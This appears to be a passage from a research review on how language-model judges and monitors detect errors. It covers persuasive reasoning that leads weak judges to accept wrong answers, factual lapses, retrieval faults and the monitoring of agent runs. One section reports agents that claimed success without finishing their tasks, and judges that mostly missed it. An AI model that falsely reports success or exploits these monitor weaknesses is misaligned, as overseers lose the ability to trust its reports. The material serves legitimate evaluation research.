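Agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct, and the pass rate is the share of answers it accepts. Overconfidence is the percentage of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and conservativeness is the percentage that are right but rejected. Both depend on how often the answers were right, so comparing question sets requires converting overconfidence to a share of wrong answers and conservativeness to a share of right answers.

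The table shows Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judging answers by the larger Qwen3-32B. The last two rows convert the percentages into counts.

| Measure | Natural Questions, without → with reasoning | GSM8K, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 54.6% → 41.2% | 81.6% → 95.6% |
| Pass rate | 63.8% → 93.6% | 81.8% → 99.8% |
| Overconfidence | 36.8% → 58.4% | 2.2% → 4.2% |
| Conservativeness | 8.6% → 0.4% | 16.2% → 0.2% |
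| Wrong answers caught | 138 → 30 of 322 | 10 → 0 of 21 |
| Right answers accepted | 135 → 176 of 178 | 398 → 478 of 479 |

The counts show that the judge began to accept nearly every answer in both subjects when it saw the reasoning. This lowered agreement on Natural Questions, where most answers were wrong, and raised it on GSM8K, where nearly all were right. The changes in agreement therefore don't show that the reasoning made the judge worse at evaluating facts and better at evaluating mathematics.

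### Weak and strong judges

For a fairer comparison, Tu and colleagues built a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems, all written by Qwen3-8B. The next table shows their results converted to sensitivity and specificity. They class only the last three judges as strong, which these were by the standards of 2025.

| Judge | Natural Questions: sensitivity | Natural Questions: specificity | MATH500: sensitivity | MATH500: specificity |
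|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.84 → 0.96 | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.89 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 → 0.19 | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.66 → 0.13 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.17 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.56 | 0.30 → 0.46 | 0.97 → 0.79 |

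When shown the reasoning, the two small Qwen judges lost most of their ability to catch errors on both factual and mathematical questions. They missed more than four fifths of the wrong answers in each subject.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. On Natural Questions, Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning. But 77% of those answers were wrong, so a judge that only became stricter would also agree with the truth more often. Claude caught more wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%, so its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. GPT-4o's also fell slightly, and only DeepSeek's rose, from 0.73 to 0.76.

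On HotpotQA, GPT-4o and DeepSeek again caught more wrong answers, and again they rejected so many more right ones that their balanced accuracy fell.

None of these results fit the prediction. All three strong judges caught more factual errors when they could see the reasoning, though GPT-4o's gain was tiny. On the balanced mathematics set, two of the three caught fewer errors. Oddly, GPT-4o caught 69 of the 70 wrong answers in that set without seeing or writing any working. It may have remembered some of the answers, because the problems have been public since 2021.

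### Length, fluency and support for the answer

Strong judges did worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, its reasoning cut GPT-4o's sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.13 and Claude's from 0.88 to 0.37. On GSM8K, GPT-4o caught 6 of the 22 wrong answers, down from 17, and Claude caught 16, down from 19. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked more plausible and better structured than the small Qwen model's, but they did not measure this.

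The researchers tested fluency and truth separately by adding four sentences of general knowledge to the start of each chain of reasoning, including one that says the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. All four were initially true and irrelevant to the question. The researchers then made them false step by step, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives pass rates on Natural Questions for a set of answers, 44.8% of which were right.

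| Reasoning shown | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 74.8% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| Original chain | 91.0% | 97.2% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Four true sentences added | 61.0% | 92.8% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| One sentence false | 58.8% | 95.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Two false | 51.4% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Three false | 52.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| All false | 47.6% | 95.2% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

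Adding sentences made every chain longer but lowered the pass rates, so length alone cannot be what persuades the judges. Most of the fall came from sentences that were true but irrelevant. Making them false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by a further 2 to 13 points, but GPT-4o accepted more answers with all the sentences false than with all of them true. (In the published prompts, the version labelled "three" contains four false claims and the one labelled "all" contains three, so the last two rows may be swapped.) The position of the true sentences also mattered, and GPT-4o's pass rate was 39.2% when they came at the end of the chain instead of the start.

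DeepSeek accepted only 1% of the answers when 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones. A lower pass rate here therefore doesn't show better judgement. The false sentences also concerned common knowledge and had no bearing on the answer, so they are a poor substitute for a false date that the answer depends on.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer to isolating what persuades a judge by comparing plausible explanations with vacuous ones, which had the same format but gave no support for the answer. It tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text. When the judges saw a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With a vacuous explanation, they accepted 10%. So most of the persuasive effect came from the explanation's content. Explanations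 written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

### Whether a false fact leaves a mark

A long reasoning chain about a fact usually contains other information that can help a judge spot a wrong answer. One question in the study by Tu and colleagues is who the girl is in Green Day's video for "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B's chain puts the song on the wrong album, suggests that the girl may have been a fan, and ends with the wrong name, hedged with "I think". A judge that couldn't name her could still detect the hedging or the album error. This may be why the strong judges became stricter on factual answers when they were shown Qwen's chains. A more polished chain would contain fewer such clues.

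Reasoning errors also don't always show in the written reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, used a monitor that checks each statement in a chain of reasoning against the question and the earlier statements. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it found no flaw in 18.7% of the chains with wrong answers and at least one flaw in 67.2% of the chains with right answers. Many of the flaws in the chains with right answers may be real, but the monitor's balanced accuracy in judging whether an answer is right is only 0.57.

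Mathematical working does seem to contain some visible signs of error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had three models judge answers with and without the working. When shown the working, the judges caught 72% of a small model's wrong GSM8K answers that they had accepted without it. The figure was 60% after the small model was trained further on people's preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training removes clues by making all the model's responses more fluent. Some of the catches may only reflect a second attempt at a hard case. Nineteen students who judged competition problems got no visible benefit from the working. Their verdicts were correct 84% of the time without it and 81% with it.

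Better evidence that mathematics is easier to check comes from judges that can work through a problem themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and let the judges reason before giving a verdict. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a judge accepted were counted. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were consistently larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on tasks that depend on knowledge. This fits the argument that mathematics is easier to check because a judge can redo a calculation, whereas it can't work out a fact such as a date.

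The argument therefore has some support for judges that rework the problem, but the results of Tu and colleagues do not support it. Their judges had no room to check a derivation, and the results mainly show that a coherent case for an answer sways judges in both subjects. A direct test would insert either a false fact or an invalid step into otherwise identical chains of reasoning, and record whether each judge knew the fact.

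### Judges that can search

If judges miss false facts because they lack the right ones, supplying those facts should help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) sent each question to a web search engine and gave the judge the top three results. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B judged its own answers correctly.

| Questions | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
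| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% |
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% |

In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the same judge started from almost the same level on the same model's answers, at 58% on Natural Questions and 59% on HotpotQA. Showing it the reasoning lowered these figures to 33% and 45%. The samples and prompts differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a contrast. The judge needed information from a source other than the model that had made the error. But search results often contain the answer itself, so the judge may only have to compare two answers, as the physics monitors could when they had the reference.

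Search helped less when the same judge assessed answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding 3 to 16 points. Search also made judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items. The researchers therefore let the judge decide from memory when it was confident, search when it was not, and pass the item to a person if it was still unsure. When at most 20% of its verdicts were allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could decide 82% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 7% from memory alone.

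A better prompt can sometimes improve a judge's accuracy about as much as an external tool does. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two long factual responses, one of which contained planted errors. Fact-checking by web search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with a detailed prompt that told it to write its own response first. GPT-4o had apparently learned many of the facts but did not use them without the detailed prompt. For mathematics, the tool was code execution, and the results were mixed. On GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with the tool were right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the detailed prompt alone did better.

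Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, also found that a judge could accept claims that contradicted its own answers. They let the judge search three times, summarising what it found and refining the query after each round. They compared its verdicts with those of three people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o mini judged its own HotpotQA answers, kappa was 0.38 from memory, 0.58 after a single search and 0.70 with the full procedure.

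They then examined 100 cases where the searching judge still disagreed with the people. Missing evidence accounted for 15 and a misunderstood question for 23. The largest group was 32 reasoning errors, in which the judge found accurate evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

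## Missing facts, unused facts and misleading documents

Many answers that researchers grade as factual errors have causes other than a missing fact. A model might say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 because it never learned the right date, because it learned the date but failed to use it, or because it read a document that gave the wrong date.

In Reason's scheme, missing knowledge leads to mistakes and unused knowledge leads to lapses. Following a bad document is closest to a mistake, because the model carries out its plan but starts from a false premise. All three failures can produce the same sentence, but a monitor that catches one may miss another.

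### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether each model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To measure storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if the model usually succeeded at either task.

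The recall test had four questions, two of them in the reverse direction, which the model answered without the article. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass, the model had to answer all four correctly more often than not.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. By reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The strongest models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 percentage points.

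Many of strong models' factual errors may therefore be lapses. The test probably overstates their share somewhat, because a model that fails one of the four questions counts as unable to recall the fact. Developers also probably prioritise Wikipedia in training, so models may have stored fewer facts from other sources.

Lapses also occur partway through a chain of thought. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models 2,500 problems. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the fault was factual, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small models answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly. The problems came from a dataset that the researchers also used for mathematical training, so some of these "facts" may be mathematical rules. The result also depends on the larger model finding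 the right step.

### Checking the deciding facts one at a time

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one describes a prominent theoretical physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked two check questions: whether Einstein received the prize, and whether Witten did.

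The four model families, each tested at two levels of reasoning, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of questions. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low reasoning setting.

| Check questions answered correctly | Questions | Wrong choices | Error rate | Share of all wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,233 | 424 | 19% | 60.66% |
| One | 667 | 266 | 40% | 38.05% |
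| Neither | 25 | 9 | 36% | 1.29% |

Claude made most of its wrong choices on questions where it had answered both checks correctly. In each of the eight settings, both checks were wrong for at most 5.50% of the wrong choices, with the highest share coming from DeepSeek's reasoning model. Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors are failures to use a fact rather than gaps in knowledge.

The 5.50% figure understates how much ignorance could contribute. The true answers to the two checks are always opposite, so a model that lacks the relevant fact and answers "no" to both still gets one right. Claude answered "no" to both in 73% of the cases where it got exactly one right. Ignorance could account for about 1% to 39% of Claude's errors, depending on how many of those cases reflect it.

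Lucky guesses are less of a problem for the 60.66%. A model that gives opposite answers at random is as likely to get both checks wrong as both right. Claude got both wrong in only nine of its errors, so luck probably explains few of the 424 errors where it got both right.

When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 0.2%. Claude could compare the candidates when given the facts, so its difficulty was in recalling the deciding fact. More reasoning also lowered Claude's error rate, to 6.2%, and reduced the number of errors with both checks right from 424 to 66. Gemini's error rate, however, rose slightly with more reasoning, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

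The test does not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the most confusable pairs from more than 9,000 scientists. It also does not show why a model picks the wrong name. Hu and colleagues suspect that frequent associations in the training data cause the errors, but they could not inspect that data. A simple preference for famous people does not explain the errors, because Claude erred on 17% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and on 34% of the others.

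A second set of 500 questions puts the deciding fact in the prompt. One example in the paper asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. This resembles a rule-based mistake, because "walk short distances" is normally a good rule but doesn't work here. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

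False associations can also be hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training, it declined 82% of the questions where its wrong answer was not strongly associated with the question's subject, but only 33% of those where a false association had produced the error.

### Wrong beliefs, distraction and unstable answers

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, some of the same researchers (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) then sorted errors by cause. They took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and separately tested it on the knowledge or skill each question required. They also had the model answer each original question six more times.

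The separate test differed between datasets. TriviaQA questions came with retrieved text, so the researchers removed it and measured whether the model favoured the right answer or a wrong one. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed the story and supplied the correct sequence of calculations with the results left blank. For DROP, which requires counting or calculating from a passage, they cut the passage down to one or two relevant sentences.

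| Cause | Separate test | Six repeated answers | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Clearly favours a wrong answer | Not used | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Missing knowledge | No clear preference | Not used | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Distraction by context | Passes | Five or six wrong | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable answer | Passes | Two to four wrong | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

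The remaining errors fit none of the four groups. The percentages are not strictly comparable between datasets because the tests and their passing thresholds differ.

The labels also mean different things in different subjects. A model that passes the GSM8K test can do the arithmetic when given the method. If it still gets the original problem wrong almost every time, it may have misread the problem or chosen the wrong method, so "distraction" on GSM8K probably includes many mistakes in Reason's sense. "Missing knowledge" on GSM8K means unreliable arithmetic, which is closer to a slip. On TriviaQA, "distraction" means the model favoured the right answer from memory but gave a wrong one when it had the retrieved text.

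Tong and colleagues designed a detector for distraction. It finds the word or phrase in the question that most affects the model's preference between its answer and a rival one, removes it, and repeats the search. One question asks for a musician with the record label Warner Bros. Records who was not associated with the act All-Stars. The right answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton. If it chose Clapton because of the record label, then after the label is removed, the clue about the All-Stars should have the most influence. When an answer is correct, removing the main clue should instead leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

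The table compares this detector's AUROC with that of other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column covers only the scientist questions where the model had the relevant facts.

| Detector | Scientists, facts known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Best-known-facts probe | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
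| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Comparison with reference text | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The second row shows the probe that did best of the three on the scientist questions. The comparison with reference text had an advantage on those questions because it had access to both scientists' full profiles.

These scores are for whole datasets, so they do not directly show which causes of error the keyword detector catches. It did best on TriviaQA, where distraction caused only 11% of errors, and worst on GSM8K, where it caused 47%. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in multi-step mathematics may be spread over many steps instead of depending on one phrase. The results on the scientist questions support their account better. The detector's AUROC was 0.91 on questions where the model knew the facts, with distraction causing 57% of errors, and 0.79 on the full set, with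 distraction causing 35%.

The effects of removing keywords are also only part of the classifier's input. When the classifier used only the changes these removals caused in the model's internal activity, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.76. Removing random words instead gave an AUROC of 0.63.

Repeated sampling worked poorly on the scientist questions with known facts, where semantic entropy was close to chance and SelfCheckGPT only slightly better. This is surprising if unused facts behave like human lapses, because a second attempt should then often produce the right answer. A model can apparently overlook a fact it knows as consistently as it repeats a false belief, and sampling misses stable errors of either kind. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT did better than keyword removal, although unstable answers made up a smaller share of errors there (20%) than on the scientist questions with known facts (26%).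 Combining the two detectors raised AUROC on GSM8K to 0.82, so they seem to catch partly different errors.

### When the answer comes from retrieved documents

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step selects passages from a collection of documents and the model answers from them instead of from memory. This can supply a missing fact, but it also adds new ways to fail.

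*Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates three of these failures. A sensible search may fail to return the evidence, the model may search for the wrong thing, such as the wrong person, or it may have enough evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) adds a failure that resembles a lapse, in which the model answers from the snippets in the search results without opening any passages.

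*FAIR-RAG* (2025) gives rates for a similar breakdown of 200 errors by one retrieval system. The errors come equally from TriviaQA and three sets of questions that require combining facts.

| Where the error arose | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search did not retrieve the evidence | 32.5% |
| The model had the right evidence but wrote a flawed answer | 31.0% |
| The system's own decision-making modules went wrong | 36.5% |

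Failed retrieval and flawed answers from good evidence were about equally common. The second row combines misreading a passage with drawing a bad inference from it, so the rates cannot show which was more frequent. The third row is specific to this system's design.

The balance can be very different with harder questions or a weaker model. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), the retrieved text contained the answer to 77.2% of questions in MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, but an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 23.6% of all the questions correctly. Text that contains the answer may still lack other facts needed to work it out. Under a stricter standard, which required the text to include all the linking people, places or things, reasoning failures still outnumbered retrieval failures in five of six combinations of model and question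 set.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which separates retrieval failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations in answers to legal questions, reports that hallucinations tend to be more common when retrieval is poor. This may be because models without the right passage answer from memory or guess.

### What a faithfulness check misses

The usual monitor for such systems is a faithfulness check, which compares the answer with the retrieved text. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts a fault when the answer contradicts the text, for example by giving a different dose, or adds a clinical claim that the text does not support. It does not count omissions or refusals to answer, because neither introduces a false claim.

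A faithful answer can therefore be wrong. Suppose the question about the Moon landing and the Berlin Wall comes with a retrieved page, and the model already has the right date for the landing.

| Retrieved page | Answer | Faithful to the page? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall fell in 1989 | 20 years | Yes | Yes |
| The Wall fell in 1991 | 22 years | Yes | No |
| The Wall fell in 1991 | 20 years, using 1989 from memory | No | Yes |
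| The Wall went up in 1961 | "The Wall went up in 1961" | Yes | No, it does not answer the question |

In the second row, the check passes an error that came from the document. In the third, it flags a model for correctly ignoring a bad document. The instructions in *Reasoning's Razor*, discussed below, would pass the fourth answer because they accept anything the text supports, even if it is irrelevant to the question. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately for this reason.

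*MAM-AI* avoids the problem of bad documents by giving each model highly relevant guideline passages for the same 2,989 questions about mothers and newborns. This isolates how well the model follows its sources, but the score is an upper bound on performance in real use, where the search may return the wrong passages.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that judges each step of a model's reasoning against a text, counts invalid conclusions and missed information as unfaithful, as well as unsupported claims. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from checks that count only unsupported claims.

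### Detectors that reason before they decide

A faithfulness detector can reason about the text before giving its verdict, which might help it spot bad inferences. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues compared detectors with and without this step on six datasets in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). They used the probability each detector gave to the word for "fail" as its score, so they could vary the threshold for raising a flag.

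Reasoning raised the accuracy of Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect unfaithful answers, from 71.9% to 83.0% at its default threshold. But with reasoning, the model also flagged 17.3% of the faithful answers at that threshold. The next table shows its sensitivity when the researchers limited the share of faithful answers it could flag.

| False alarms allowed | Sensitivity without reasoning | Sensitivity with reasoning |
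|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| 3% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| 15% | 71.6% | 77.9% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful. With false alarms limited to 1% of faithful answers, both versions wrongly flag about nine, but the version that reasons catches about 35 unfaithful answers, while the version without reasoning catches about 46. At its default threshold, the reasoning version would catch about 83 but raise about 156 false alarms.

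This happens because reasoning pushes the detector's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the detector is wrong. In false alarms, the probability of a "fail" verdict tended to rise steadily as the detector reasoned. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold has to be above the scores of almost all faithful answers. If some of those scores are close to 1, the detector will miss real errors that score even slightly lower.

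QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, showed the same trade-off on average, though results differed widely between datasets. With reasoning, its average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.8%, while its average sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 51.8% to 39.2%.

| Dataset | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 84.8% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 45.9% |
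| PubMedQA | 89.6% → 83.7% | 54.0% → 23.6% |
| RAGTruth | 83.6% → 77.8% | 14.4% → 10.6% |
| CovidQA | 85.1% → 94.8% | 26.6% → 70.6% |
| DROP | 54.7% → 80.4% | 7.0% → 6.4% |
| FinanceBench | 60.2% → 89.5% | 10.2% → 15.8% |

Accuracy rose most on DROP and FinanceBench. DROP answers often depend on a calculation, and many answers about company finances probably do too. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B was only slightly better than chance on DROP, so it may need to work through the calculation to recognise a bad inference. But even with reasoning, it caught few errors on either dataset at a 1% false alarm rate.

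CovidQA was the clearest exception to the trade-off. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so a stricter limit on false alarms reduced sensitivity only slightly. Averaging the scores from the versions with and without reasoning worked even better, with a sensitivity of 79.2% at 1% false alarms. Across the six datasets, Chegini and colleagues found that this average generally matched or beat the better version on both accuracy and sensitivity, but it requires running the detector twice.

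## Wrong plans and failed actions in long agent runs

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine, a booking system or a code interpreter, often over dozens of steps. Software usually records each call and the tool's response, which makes it easier to tell a plan from its execution in an agent run than in a single answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest train tickets from Leeds to London on 14 May, returning on 15 May, with seats in the quiet coach.

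| Step | What the agent does | Tool's response | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for trains on "2027-05-41" | "Error: invalid date" | Slip: mistyped argument |
| 2 | Searches again with the right dates | List of single fares | None |
| 3 | Buys the cheapest single for each day | "Payment accepted" | Mistake: a return ticket would have cost less |
| 4 | Reserves seats in an ordinary coach | "Seats reserved" | Lapse: forgotten constraint |

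The mistake is in step 3, where the agent correctly carries out a wrong plan. A monitor can catch the lapse by comparing step 4 with the request. To catch the mistake, it has to know about return fares already, because the record has no information about them. If monitors resemble people, the slip should be the easiest of the three errors to catch and the mistake the hardest.

But some slips produce no error message. If the agent had typed "2027-05-16", the search would have run normally. Studies therefore need to test the value of an error message separately from the difference between slips and mistakes.

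### Faults with and without an error message

Agents notice a failed tool call much more reliably when the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so balanced accuracy was about 0.82 for explicit errors and 0.66 for wrong values. Detection rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters were within a percentage point of each other, so the kind of error message hardly mattered. The faults were all in the tools, so the experiment tests how much an error message helps but doesn't compare an agent's own slips with its mistakes.

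A separate monitor may not help much when a tool returns wrong data without an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied 15 real online services that can fail this way. When a language model judged the tool results, about 70% of the agents' answers were still wrong, whether its verdict was only advice or blocked the result. The paper proposes getting other data to compare the result with. For example, if a database reports 340 shipped orders and 60 unshipped ones, it should report 400 in total. With evidence from checks like this, 0% to 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the agent's model.

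An agent can also fail without any tool going wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which agents reported success without completing the task. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, some agents had read the relevant data but never made the requested change. The best language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, and the judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. Simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The run records therefore contained usable signs of failure, although the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to each benchmark.

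### Slips in tool calls and faults in plans

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) compares error types most directly. It gave an agent its previous plan, a set of linked tool calls, and the results so far, then asked it to explain what had gone wrong and revise the plan. A language model marked each explanation on five criteria, including whether it identified the root cause and the later steps affected. The table gives the average mark out of 100 for cases where the error was in the latest round. Some rows combine several of the benchmark's 14 error types.

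| Fault | Closest human error | DeepSeek V4-Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter name, value or type | Slip | 82 | 54 |
| Required parameter left out | Lapse | 82 | 58 |
| Required tool call left out | Lapse | 74 | 36 |
| Steps wrongly ordered or linked | Mostly a mistake | 73 | 37 |
| Wrong tool chosen | Mistake | 76 | 42 |
| Unnecessary tool call | No close match | 69 | 32 |
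| Tool timed out | None, since the tool failed | 72 | 44 |

Both models diagnosed faulty parameters better than faulty plans, as the human studies would predict. Of the two lapses, they diagnosed a missing parameter better than a missing tool call. The simulated tools were told to return an error for invalid calls, and a missing parameter conflicts with the tool's list of requirements, but a missing tool call conflicts with no such list.

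Timeouts fit the prediction less well, because they are easy to notice but DeepSeek scored no higher on them than on plan errors. This may be due to the scoring, since an agent that notices a timeout can still lose marks for not naming its cause, which the record may not show. The marks measure how well the agent diagnosed the error, so a low mark does not mean that the agent missed it. Every case contained a fault, so the results also give no false-alarm rate. The judge, itself a version of DeepSeek V4-Flash, gave the same mark as people about 81% of the time.

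Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, provide errors that agents made without deliberate insertion, although they wrote some of the agents' instructions to provoke errors. Their benchmark has 148 records, most from agents answering research questions and the rest from agents fixing software bugs. Four annotators marked 841 errors in three groups:

- Reasoning errors include inventing facts, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool and writing badly formatted output.
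- Planning and coordination errors include forgetting earlier information, repeating calls needlessly and drifting from the goal.
- System execution errors include timeouts, failed logins and missing files.

These groups do not match the distinction between slips and mistakes. A malformed tool call counts as a reasoning error, although it is closer to a slip, and many system errors are not the agent's fault. The individual categories are therefore more useful than the groups for testing the human prediction.

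In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They also tested their company's own method, which uses GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately and then the run as a whole. In the table, "type" is the F1 score for naming the kinds of error in a record. "Step" is the share of flagged steps that annotators also marked, and "both" is the share of flags with the right step and type.

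| Monitor | Research: type | Step | Both | Software: type | Step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, separate checks | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole record | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whole record | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

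How the monitor read the record mattered more than which model was used. When GPT-5.4 read the whole record at once, it could often identify the kinds of error but rarely locate them. The step score ignores errors that the monitor misses, so the high step scores for separate checks don't show that the method found most errors.

The separate checks had an F1 score of 0.67 for formatting errors, which include malformed tool calls, 0.58 for forgotten context, and only 0.40 for errors in task orchestration, the coordination of subtasks. That order fits the prediction, but two other scores do not. The checks also scored 0.67 for needless repetition, which is a planning fault, and only 0.50 for missing files and pages, which normally produce an explicit error.

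The 2025 models, which read whole records, show a similar mixture.

| Category | Closest human error | F1 for most models | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting error | Slip | 0.23–0.57 | 0.57 |
| Forgotten context | Lapse | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Wrong tool chosen | Mistake | 0.00–0.08 | 0.53 |
| Poor task orchestration | Mistake | 0.00–0.08 | 0.47 |
| Drift from the goal | Mistake or lapse | 0.05 or less for half | 0.70 |

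Most models recognised formatting errors better than lapses or planning mistakes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on drift from the goal, higher than any reported score for formatting errors. As with DeltaBench, frequency may explain some of the general pattern, because formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors. Some models scored a perfect 1.00 on timeouts, but these and other system execution errors were too rare for a reliable comparison.

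The category scores therefore partly support the prediction. Monitors tend to do well on malformed calls, but they can detect a planning fault just as easily if it leaves a visible pattern, such as the same call repeated ten times.

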